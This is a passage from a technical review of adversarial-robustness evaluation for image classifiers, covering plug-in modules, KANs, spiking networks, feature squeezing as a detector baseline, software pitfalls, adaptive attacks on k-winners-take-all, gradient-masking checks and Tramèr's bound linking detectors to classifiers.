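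Matched training reversed the ranking under the L∞ budget used in the search. NERO-Net was 8 points ahead under FGSM with ordinary training, but almost 7 points behind under AutoAttack after PGD training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack over the whole test set was 33.96%, compared with about 40% for NSGA-Net. The abstract gives NERO-Net's overall accuracy as 40%, but that figure excludes images the network misclassified before the attack. The original PGD-trained challenge network scored 44.04% on the full test set.

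Valentim and colleagues suggest that the PGD recipe suited the small network better, since NERO-Net has about eight times as many parameters and may need longer training. That is plausible, and Bai and colleagues' experience with DeiT-S supports it. But a fair test would have to tune the recipe for both NERO-Net and NSGA-Net.

NERO-Net kept its lead under L2 attacks after PGD training, and the lead grew from 3 points under the one-step attack to 10. This is the evolved design's best result, especially as the search never used L2 attacks. However, the result is hard to interpret because NERO-Net is larger than NSGA-Net, and a larger version of NSGA-Net might have done as well.

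### Plug-in modules and the A3 result

A plug-in module is a small component that researchers insert into an existing network, so the networks being compared are almost identical. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposed one called A3, which weakens the signals inside a network by different amounts in different channels. A channel is the output of one filter across the image.

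In ResNet-18, A3 sits after the last block of layers and works as follows:

1. Average each channel over the image and multiply the list of averages by a learned matrix.
2. Use the result to mark some of the channels.
3. Add up the absolute signals in all channels (s₁) and in the marked channels (s₂).
4. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which always lies between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

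For example, if s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is about 0.67. The marked channels shrink to about a third of their strength and the others to about two thirds.

During training, the module also produces an amplified version of the signals as a negative example. One extra loss term penalises the network if its predictions on attacked images are worse from the weakened signals than from the amplified ones. Another makes the weakened outputs for attacked and unaltered images more similar to each other and less similar to the amplified outputs. The module adds only 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, so the increase in network size explains little of its effect.

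Gonçalves and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested it with several attacks. In their own ensemble, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under each of FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack. They also trained the network with the A3 module and then switched the module off for the test.

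| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | Own ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 49.12% | 46.05% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56% | 48.73% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 51.04% | 47.28% |

The headline gain of 4.99 points comes from the paper's own ensemble. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 3.00 points, and 2.44 of those remain when the module is off. Most of the extra robustness therefore comes from training with A3 and its losses, and running the module adds only 0.56 points.

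Switching on the A3 module raises accuracy under 20-step PGD by 7.1 points. However, AutoAttack then finds adversarial examples for 11.4% of images where PGD finds none, compared with 4.8% without the module. This suggests that A3 mainly makes PGD less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues ran the usual checks for gradient masking and the module passed, but these checks are meant to detect gross failures and can miss a modest weakening of one attack.

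Moving the module shows the same discrepancy. Placing A3 after the first block instead of the last lowered accuracy by 6.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.26 points under AutoAttack. A designer who tested only with PGD would therefore see a large advantage in the later position.

Much of the gain depends on the extra losses. Without the ranking loss, which compares the weakened and amplified predictions, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.41%, only 1.13 points above the PGD baseline. Training the unmodified ResNet-18 with TRADES raised accuracy to 46.98%, nearly as much as adding A3 to PGD training. A3 also improved accuracy by 2.29 points when Gonçalves and colleagues combined it with TRADES, so it isn't just a substitute for a better loss.

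### How often a gain persists

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested earlier modules, and their results show how often an add-on helps. Six of these modules change the network's internal signals: CAS, CIFS, FSR, FPCM, EMFF and FTA2C. The researchers added each one to ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10, and trained each network with PGD training, TRADES and MART (a variant that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong). This gives 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, each between a network with the module and the same network trained the same way without it.

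The modules improved on the unmodified network in 29 of the 36 cases under 20-step PGD, but in 18 under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack every time. A3 raised it in all six of its comparisons, by 1.41 to 3.44 points.

These counts are biased because Gonçalves and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method. They used the official code and recommended settings, but that doesn't guarantee each rival performed at its best. The 36 cases also aren't independent, since they involve only six modules and two networks. Still, a rate of about one half is reason for caution about claims that a module improves a PGD-trained network.

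There are fewer comparisons of whole architectures. DeiT-S lost its lead over ResNet-50 when ResNet-50 was given GELU activations. NERO-Net fell behind NSGA-Net under the L∞ budget but kept its lead under L2. Three comparisons are too few to establish a general rate, but a lead measured without adversarial training is clearly a poor guide to the ranking after it.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Researchers also claim robustness for new families of networks. An ordinary network multiplies each input to a unit by a learned weight, adds the products and applies a fixed activation function. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) instead learns a separate curve for each connection and adds the results. Designers can adjust the shape and flexibility of these curves, so "KAN" covers many architectures.

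*KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) reviews six earlier studies of KAN robustness, whose findings conflict. On MNIST, Ostanin and colleagues found that a KAN was slightly more accurate than an ordinary fully connected network on unaltered images but lost more accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Dong and colleagues found the KAN more robust on time series and attributed this to a lower Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a small change in the input can change the output. Alter and colleagues found that convolutional KANs were generally more robust than ordinary convolutional networks of comparable size.

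Djosic and colleagues compared an ordinary network with four KAN variants on MNIST. The two variants built from Fourier and Chebyshev functions were the most robust under PGD, but their accuracy dropped severely under random noise. The ordinary network was the most robust to noise but among the weakest under PGD. The two variants' results call for caution because they may be a sign of gradient masking, though the comparison also depends on how strong the noise was.

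Adversarial training has a better record here. Schumacher and colleagues designed a KAN with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but an adversarially trained KAN did better in their tests. Ibrahum and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness across KANs and ordinary networks, as did adding random noise to the input and taking a majority vote over the predictions. Which architecture was more robust depended on the design. A KAN version of MLP-Mixer was generally more robust than the original, while a standard KAN was generally less robust than an ordinary fully connected network.

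Meymani and Razavi-Far's benchmark compares three KAN architectures under the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with and without defences. It can show which KAN benefits most from adversarial training, but not whether KANs are more robust than conventional networks, because it includes no conventional networks. Each training batch also contains both the unaltered images and their PGD versions, whereas the 2017 recipe uses attacked images alone. Comparing these KANs with a network trained by the 2017 recipe would therefore reflect differences in training as well as architecture.

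### Spiking networks

Units in a spiking network send pulses instead of continuous values. Each unit accumulates input over time and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Firing has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. An attacker has to use a substitute too, much as attackers of feature squeezing do for the rounding filter.

Many surrogate curves work well enough for training a spiking network, but the choice can decide whether an attack succeeds. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) warns that a poor gradient estimate leads to gradient masking, so it tests several surrogates. It also applies adversarial training methods from conventional networks to spiking ones, which makes the comparison more informative than one between undefended networks.

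Earlier evaluations of spiking networks usually attacked a network using the same surrogate gradient it was trained with. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) found that changing the surrogate's shape or parameters could produce stronger attacks. It argues that evaluations with a single surrogate, often on shallow networks, had led researchers to conclude wrongly that spiking networks were more robust than conventional ones.

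Giving a spiking network and a conventional one the same PGD training is not enough for a fair comparison, because the same attack can be much weaker against the spiking network and can make it look more robust than it is. The remedy is to attack the spiking network with several surrogate gradients in turn and count it as fooled if any of them works. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) does this with FGSM, ten-step PGD and both versions of APGD, and adds the gradient-free Square Attack.

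### A rotation-equivariant quantum model

In *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) asked whether building a symmetry into a model makes it robust. Their quantum classifier is designed so that rotating an image doesn't change the prediction. It reads pixel values along concentric rings and separates each ring's average brightness from the patterns around it. An attacker gains nothing from changes that don't affect the features the classifier uses, but can still alter those features.

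Krumtünger and colleagues tested the quantum model against an attacker who had no access to it and couldn't query it. The attacker made adversarial examples using four conventional models trained on the same kind of data, including a linear classifier and a ResNet-18. Even the linear classifier's examples often fooled the quantum model, particularly on datasets where the quantum model relied on the rings' average brightness. The researchers concluded that symmetry alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

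They then compared two remedies on the same quantum model. The first removed the channel for average brightness and otherwise used ordinary training. The second was adversarial training in which half the images were perturbed by attacks generated against the linear classifier. Adversarial training helped more against attacks generated on the linear classifier and a small fully connected network. Removing the channel helped more against attacks generated on ResNet-18 and another convolutional network, and it preserved more accuracy on clean images.

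This resembles a replacement test, but the reference is much weaker than PGD training because the training attacks targeted a separate linear model instead of the quantum model. The adversarially trained classifier was more accurate on images attacked using that linear model than on unaltered ones, the same warning sign as in the FGSM-trained networks of 2017. Krumtünger and colleagues left white-box attacks to future work, so removing the channel has not yet been tested against an attacker who can use the quantum model's own gradients.

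## Feature squeezing as a reference point, alone and beside PGD training

Feature squeezing has not held up under attack as well as PGD training, whose record made it a common reference. Researchers still use feature squeezing as a baseline, mostly because it is convenient and other detectors have been no safer.

### Why a defeated detector stays in use

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) chose feature squeezing as the baseline for their detector of attacks on systems that locate and name objects in a scene. Of the nine published detectors they checked, only feature squeezing met their three requirements. A method had to work on images more complex than MNIST or CIFAR-10, need no adversarial examples for training, and be able to check a single region of a picture, but it did not have to resist adaptive attacks.

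Feature squeezing is also easy to add to an experiment, because it works with any image classifier without retraining and its code is public. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) compared it with seven other detectors, choosing all eight partly because their source code was available.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also use "feature squeezing" as the name of a category of methods, which includes a later detector by Liang and colleagues. Liang's detector sets the strength of its filters by the image's entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, and flags the image if filtering changes the predicted class. The original feature squeezing is the obvious baseline for new detectors of this kind to improve on.

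There was also no unbeaten detector to use instead. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017, and Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no robust detector existed yet. The choice was fairly narrow too. The 2019 survey by Wiyatno and colleagues lists twenty ways of making a classifier more robust but only five for detecting attacks.

### What the software runs under this name

A row labelled "feature squeezing" in a table of results may refer only to colour-depth reduction, not to the full detector. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library of attacks and defences, has a class called FeatureSqueezing in its *art.defences.preprocessor* module. The class reduces the number of colour levels and returns the altered image. It does not compare predictions on the original and altered images, has no threshold, and cannot reject an image. Median smoothing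 is a separate class, SpatialSmoothing, and the module has no non-local means filter.

The library's three detectors are in another module, *art.defences.detector.evasion*. One trains a network to tell clean images from attacked ones, another does the same with the classifier's internal activations, and the third scans those activations for unusual groups of values. None of them compares predictions before and after squeezing, so a researcher who wants Xu and colleagues' detector must find it elsewhere or build it from the library's parts.

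The settings of the FeatureSqueezing class matter as well:

- The default is 8 bits, which is what an ordinary image already has. An unaltered image passes through unchanged, and so does an FGSM attack at 8/255, which moves each pixel by exactly eight levels. Anyone who forgets to lower this setting is in effect testing an undefended network.
- By default the filter runs only at prediction time. Switching it on during training as well produces a different defence, because the network then learns from squeezed images.
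- The library estimates gradients through the filter with BPDA. An attack generated on the filtered classifier therefore takes the filter into account, while one generated on the bare classifier and filtered afterwards does not.

The documentation warns users about the defence's limitations and links to Sharma and Chen's paper on bypassing it.

ARES, another robustness library, also has bit-depth reduction as a plain input filter with its own gradient rule, but its parameter is the number of steps rather than the number of bits. A value of 4 gives three cutoffs, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the pixel range, whereas 4 bits in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox give sixteen levels. Two papers could therefore both report "feature squeezing, 4" after testing very different filters.

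The metric a paper reports for feature squeezing suggests which version the researchers ran. Accuracy probably means they ran a filter, and a detection rate probably means they ran the detector, though not necessarily with all its squeezers.

### The 2021 review of eight detectors

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the full detector, with the same combinations of squeezers as Xu and colleagues. They used half of the test images to choose a threshold that gave 5% false positives. The classifiers were small convolutional networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 98.73%, 94.98% and 89.11%. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64-by-64 images in 200 classes, they fine-tuned a larger network that reached 65%.

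All the attacks were untargeted, and the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. The table shows the average detection rate across 17 to 19 white-box attack settings per dataset, and its last column shows the false positive rate on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | What it examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet | False positives, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Typical signals in every layer | 99.8% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 100% | 10.1% |
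| SFAD | Confidence of four extra classifiers | 90.0% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 35.5% | 10.9% |
| Feature squeezing | Change in prediction after filtering | 94.6% | 43.9% | 35.1% | 28.6% | 5.1% |
| DNR | Confidence of four simpler classifiers | 67.2% | 27.2% | 34.5% | not tested | 10.0% |
| MagNet, detectors only | Errors in an autoencoder's copy | 78.7% | 10.1% | 40.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| LID | Distances to neighbouring images | 76.1% | 67.1% | 58.5% | 45.9% | 10.0% |
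| NSS | Image-quality statistics | 77.2% | 47.9% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| KD+BU | Density of similar images and model uncertainty | 53.0% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 30.6% | 3.9% |

Feature squeezing ranked second of eight detectors on MNIST, sixth on CIFAR-10, seventh on SVHN, and sixth of seven on Tiny-ImageNet. These ranks understate it a little, because the last three detectors in the table learn from adversarial examples, and two of them, LID and KD+BU, were trained on the same attack they were tested on. Among the five that need only clean images, feature squeezing was third on CIFAR-10, and the two ahead of it wrongly rejected about twice as many clean images. The comparison also understates MagNet, which ran at a much lower false positive rate than the rest. NIC's 100% in every Tiny-ImageNet test is hard to accept without an independent check.

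The average detection rate of 43.9% on CIFAR-10 is about half the 84.5% that Xu and colleagues reported at nearly the same false positive rate. The choice of attacks explains some of the difference, since the review relied less on Carlini-Wagner and much more on PGD and similar methods. But the detector also did worse against the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, catching 56.2% of its examples, compared with at least 98.1% in the original paper. The review used an untargeted version of the attack and a different network, and either could be responsible.

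Within the review, detection fell sharply as the attacker's changes grew. The table shows feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, with the budget in brackets.

| Attack | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 75.6% (5) | 56.6% (15) |
| PGD, L2 | 73.6% (0.25) | 45.4% (0.5) |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 68.3% (8/255) | 44.3% (16/255) |
| PGD, L∞ | 8.2% (8/255) | 0.2% (16/255) |

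Against PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25, feature squeezing had the highest detection rate of the eight detectors. Against PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it was seventh, and at 16/255 it was last. The L∞ attack makes much larger changes, with an L2 size of up to 1.74 at 8/255. Like Xu and colleagues, Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the misses to squeezers working best on small changes.

At 16/255, the detector flagged 0.2% of attacked images and 5.1% of clean ones, even though the attack was not designed to avoid it. A new method can therefore look far better or only slightly better than feature squeezing, depending on which attacks its designers choose.

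Attacks without gradients follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 84.2% of examples from HopSkipJump, which finishes close to the decision boundary, but only 17.8% of those from Square Attack, which had perturbation budgets of 32/255 or more. Simply rotating and shifting the image evaded the detector 77.5% of the time. MNIST was again the exception, where the detector caught even rotated and shifted digits 77.5% of the time.

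The review also tested attacks transferred from a substitute network. The average detection rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 44.5%, but the rate for L∞ PGD at 8/255 rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. Transferred attacks probably leave the target network less confident in the wrong class than direct attacks do, so squeezing changes its prediction more easily.

Aldahdooh and colleagues rate each detector's training effort, storage and prediction delay from one to three stars instead of reporting measured times. Feature squeezing gets the lowest (best) rating for training effort and storage, because it has no extra model to train or keep, and a middle rating for delay. NIC, the most accurate detector, gets the worst rating on all three. Aldahdooh and colleagues consider the delay from feature squeezing, MagNet and NIC too long for real-time applications.

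### Feature squeezing in object detection

Li and colleagues used feature squeezing as a baseline on a task it was not designed for. Their target was Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of a scene that may contain objects and then classifies each region. They extended feature squeezing to work on these regions instead of whole images.

Their own method, SCEME, checks whether an object fits its surroundings. If an attack makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a zebra crossing beside it still suggests a stop sign. SCEME combines the features of each region with signals that describe how the other regions and the whole scene influence it. A separate autoencoder for each class learns what this combination normally looks like. At test time, SCEME uses the autoencoder for the predicted class and raises an alarm if that autoencoder reproduces the combination badly.

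Li and colleagues tested attacks with three goals: making the network mislabel an object, miss it, or detect one that isn't there. They tried each goal with both faint pixel changes and simulated stickers, on two collections of everyday scenes, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked region higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Feature squeezing scored between 0.54 and 0.78 in the twelve tests, and SCEME between 0.87 and 0.99.

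They also tested the methods on 1,000 attacked stop signs, all of which Faster R-CNN misclassified. The table gives the share that each method flagged.

| False positive rate | Feature squeezing | SCEME, region features only | SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 5% | 3% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

Feature squeezing did slightly worse here than flagging regions at random, which would catch 5% of the signs at a false positive rate of 5%. The new method's 86-point lead over it is therefore weak evidence that the method is good. The autoencoders in the middle column, which used only each region's own features, are a more informative baseline. They already caught 83%, so the explicit description of context added 6 points. Li and colleagues note that a region's own features also contain some context, because deep layers of the network use information from most of the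 picture.

The comparison favours SCEME in two ways. SCEME was trained at length on the same kinds of scenes, while feature squeezing learns nothing about them. Stickers are also large, solid changes, which a small median filter or a reduction in colours will mostly fail to remove. The attackers had full access to Faster R-CNN but did not design their attacks to evade either detector, so the results don't show how well SCEME would perform against an adaptive attacker.

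### Beside PGD training

Feature squeezing is easiest to compare with PGD training when the squeezer is a plain filter, because both defences then yield an accuracy under attack. In the MNIST tests of the 1-bit filter, PGD training had the higher accuracy at ε = 0.3 and the filter had the higher accuracy at ε = 0.4, though the attack at ε = 0.4 was not designed to account for the filter.

The 2021 review allows a rough comparison between the full detector and PGD training on CIFAR-10. Under L∞ PGD at 8/255, the ordinary network classified 0.78% of images correctly, and the detector missed 91.8% of the successful attacks. At the same budget, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD. The networks and attack settings differed, but those differences are unlikely to account for so large a gap. The attack on the detector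 was also static, which is the kind feature squeezing was designed to catch.

Researchers can also use the two defences together. Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend pairing a robust classifier with a detector, arguing that attackers will need larger changes to fool the classifier and that larger changes are easier to detect. Their results support this for MagNet, which caught 0.7% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and all of them at 32/255. But feature squeezing's detection rate against PGD fell as the changes grew, so PGD training might push attackers towards the larger changes that feature squeezing more often misses.

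This can't be settled from the review, which included no adversarially trained classifier. A PGD-trained network is usually less confident than an ordinary one, which could make its wrong predictions easier to disturb. Xu et al. and Chen et al. measured gains on MNIST from putting the 1-bit filter in front of a PGD-trained network, but they did not include the detector, so those results don't settle the question either.

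### Why RobustBench has no place for the detector

Bunzel treats adversarial training, input filters and detectors as separate lines of research and describes adversarial training as the most widely benchmarked. RobustBench publicly ranks PGD training and its descendants, so researchers can look up the results a new defence has to beat. For each model, the leaderboard records the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack, the architecture, the publication and any extra training data, but not the detection rate or false positive rate.

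RobustBench's entry rules also exclude parts of feature squeezing. When the benchmark launched in 2020, its organisers restricted it to classifiers that in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same image, and don't run an optimisation procedure during prediction. The rules keep out models on which a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack would be unreliable. Rounding to fewer colour levels breaks the first rule, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The randomised cutoff that Xu and colleagues proposed in their reply breaks the second. A median filter in front of a network would satisfy all three, but the entry would then cover only the filter, not the full feature-squeezing defence.

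If the detector were submitted as an ordinary classifier, it could not reject images. It would only return the network's prediction on the original image, so AutoAttack would be run on an undefended network and would reduce its accuracy to about zero. Adding "rejected" as an eleventh class on CIFAR-10 wouldn't help, because every flagged image, attacked or not, would count as an error.

Aldahdooh and colleagues released a separate benchmark website for detectors, along with their test code. A squeezing detector can be ranked there, but the published results are for attackers who don't know a detector exists.

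## What a fair comparison with either defence requires

A new method can outscore PGD training or feature squeezing without being more robust, because it uses a larger network, faces a weaker attack or happens to do well on a small sample of test images. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a long list of checks to catch such errors, but warned researchers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and PGD training, one of the strongest defences they knew, doesn't satisfy all of them.

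### Matching the networks and the training

A new method and its baseline need the same norm, budget, training data and model size. Otherwise the new method can get credit for gains that come from the other differences. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, generated images, longer training and other changes to the recipe added 13.6 points of robust accuracy. A new loss function that contributes nothing could therefore seem to add ten points if it were tested with such a recipe against a baseline without it.

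Brooks and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving weight averaging and generated images out of their comparison of margin methods. This meant testing a stripped-down version of DyART, so their result doesn't show how the full method ranks.

Clean accuracy also needs a reference, or a defence may seem to reduce it less than it does. Bunzel gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy. A reader can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10 without knowing the same network's clean accuracy after ordinary training.

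The baseline should also be trained with a current recipe. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 challenge network has 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a PGD network trained with early stopping has 53.42%. A paper whose new method scores 50% could therefore claim to beat adversarial training only if it used the older network as its baseline. It is safest to retrain the baseline and tune it as carefully as the new method.

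When researchers quote a published score instead, Carlini and colleagues ask them to use the lowest one that any valid attack has produced. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced this to 80%, researchers should quote 80%, because quoting 99% would make a sound new method look worse than one that has already been broken.

### An adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all

A comparison of two networks that match in every respect can still be misleading if the attack works properly on only one of them. The error can be large, as one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated shows.

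Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's usual activation function with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.20, only the first two pass through. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third output to 0.71, it displaces the second, and the next layer receives a very different signal. Xiao and colleagues intended these jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy for a k-WTA ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

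Tramèr and colleagues noticed several gaps in the original tests. The gradient attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts. The black-box test relied on adversarial examples from a separately trained copy, and even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time. The tests included no attacks that query the defended network directly.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss near some test images and found that it was roughly flat between sudden jumps, each of which took only a tiny change to the image. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current image, so it gives no information about the jumps.

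Tramèr and colleagues solved this by measuring the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the average slope from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, or two million copies in total. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the first network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the second. AutoAttack, a static attack, had left Xiao and colleagues' defence with 18.50% accuracy.

Comparing the reported 50.0% with the challenge network's 44.04% would have suggested a six-point gain for a network with almost no robustness. Adding k-WTA had removed most of the benefit of adversarial training. It probably also weakened the attack that produced the training images, so the network rarely trained on changes that could make it misclassify an image. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

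No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers can't automate adaptive attacks. They found that simpler attacks usually worked better than the elaborate ones in the original papers. Attacking only the one or two parts of a defence that mattered was often enough.

### Tests for gradient masking

Some tests can show that an attack is failing before anyone has developed a better one. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checked its own defence for the five symptoms listed by Athalye and colleagues. The table shows the results to expect when an attack is working properly.

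| Test | Expected without masking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 1 step, then 40 steps | More steps lower accuracy | 76.81%, 44.83% |
| Transferred attack, then white-box attack | The white-box attack lowers accuracy further | 70.13%, 44.83% |
| Budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64 (out of 255) | Each increase lowers accuracy | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66%, 8.12% |
| Practically unlimited budget | Accuracy reaches zero | 0% |
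| 100,000 random changes to images that survived PGD | No adversarial examples | None found |

The defence passed all five tests, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points below the PGD result. Passing the tests therefore makes severe masking unlikely but doesn't confirm the reported accuracy.

If an attack fails even at a very large perturbation budget, the attack itself must be at fault. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that PGD couldn't reduce the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, to zero even with an unlimited budget. Verma and Swami (2019) reported nearly 40% accuracy for an ensemble at a budget of 0.5, although a ten-class model can achieve at most about 10% there. Tramèr and colleagues removed the components that made the ensemble's gradients unstable and lowered its accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to 5%.

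Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has had enough. If accuracy falls noticeably, the attack needed more steps. If accuracy stays stable, the test isn't conclusive, because PGD with a badly chosen step size can level off too early. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they expect a white-box attack to need between 100 and 1,000 steps.

The evaluation should also include a gradient-free attack and compare its results with the gradient attack's image by image. If each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, the network's robust accuracy against both is 50% when they fool the same images, but zero when they fool opposite halves. A table that lists the two attacks separately would not show the difference. The attacks must also differ in method, so adding BIM to PGD achieves little.

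### Faulty attack software

An attack may also fail because of its code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences. It tests 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and gives each attack the same number of forward and backward passes. For each network, it records the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each perturbation budget. An attack's "optimality" measures how close it comes to these best results, and an attack that matches them all scores 100%.

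APGD, which supplies two of AutoAttack's four attacks, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues explain that such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Optimality rates the attack, not the model's accuracy, but a researcher who used the weaker version would overestimate a defence's robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that robustness evaluations are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation.

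A paper can name the right attack but run it poorly. An easy precaution is to run the same attack code on an undefended network, where accuracy should fall to about zero, and then on a defence that others have already broken.

Publishing the code and the trained network lets other people look for mistakes without rebuilding the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as they did evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones, so a defence may be unbroken only because nobody has tried to break it.

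### One scale for detectors and classifiers

Comparing a detector with a classifier requires a common scale. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, provides one. A system handles an image successfully only if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the unaltered image and classifies it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly classifies every version of the image that the budget permits.

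Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions. A false alarm on an unaltered image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything scores zero. A PGD-trained classifier never rejects anything, so its score is its robust accuracy.

Most papers on detectors don't report this figure, but Tramèr shows how to get a lower limit from the usual results. The limit is 100% minus the sum of the error rate on clean images, the false positive rate and the share of attacks that the detector misses. The true figure may be higher because the sum can count an image twice, for example if the classifier gets the clean version wrong and the detector also rejects it.

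*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* reports a detection rate of 95.27% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 20.27% and a classifier accuracy of 78.3% on unaltered images. Subtracting the classifier's errors (21.7%), the false positives (20.27%) and the missed adversarial examples (4.73%) from 100% leaves 53.3%. The reported results therefore guarantee a robust accuracy of at least 53.3%, but only against the attacks in that test.

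For the later detector, which caught 84.5% of attacks with 4.9% false positives, the same subtraction gives 74.4%. This looks almost as good as the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, 75.28%. But 84.5% is an average over eleven attacks, and an attacker can choose whichever one works. FGSM alone brings the figure down to about 30%:

1. Out of 1,000 test images, the classifier gets about 948 right, and the detector accepts about 902 of these.
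2. FGSM fools the classifier on 85% of the 902, or 767 images.
3. The detector misses 79.2% of those, or 607 images.
4. This leaves 295 images, or 29.5%.

The calculation assumes that false alarms and successful attacks are spread evenly over the images. The attack changed each pixel by only about 4/255, half the usual budget, and was not adapted to the detector. Against Yu and colleagues' adaptive attack, which had a larger budget of 0.1, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate caught 0.8% of the adversarial examples. If that attack always fools the classifier, the defence works on at most about 0.7% of images.

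### Using classifiers to judge claims about detectors

Tramèr also proved that a detector robust at budget ε can be turned into a classifier equally robust at ε/2. Given an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, the classifier runs the detector and, if the detector accepts the image, returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the given image for one the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector assigns to that one.

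The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 of the attacked image and the detector accepts it. The search always returns the correct label because any image within ε/2 of the attacked image is within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly.

Such a search would take far too long in practice, but readers can use the theorem to judge a detector's results by comparing its score at ε with the best classifier's score at ε/2. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One had a claimed score of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, when the best classifier scored 30% at half that budget. Either that detector implied a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

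This reasoning assumes that extra computation at prediction time can't make a classifier much more robust. Tramèr admits that nobody has proved this, but he notes that adversarial training already fits attacked training images perfectly and seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem. The best guaranteed classifier he cites had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255.

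Tramèr's list includes feature squeezing, with a robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 1.0, compared with 54% for the best classifier at 0.5. The 67% appears too high. Xu and colleagues report 68.36% clean accuracy for the network and an 8.3% false positive rate for its detector, so Tramèr's formula gives at most 60%, even if the detector catches every attack. With the reported detection rate of 85.9%, it gives 46%. Tramèr may have used the network's top-5 accuracy of 88.25%, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five most likely.

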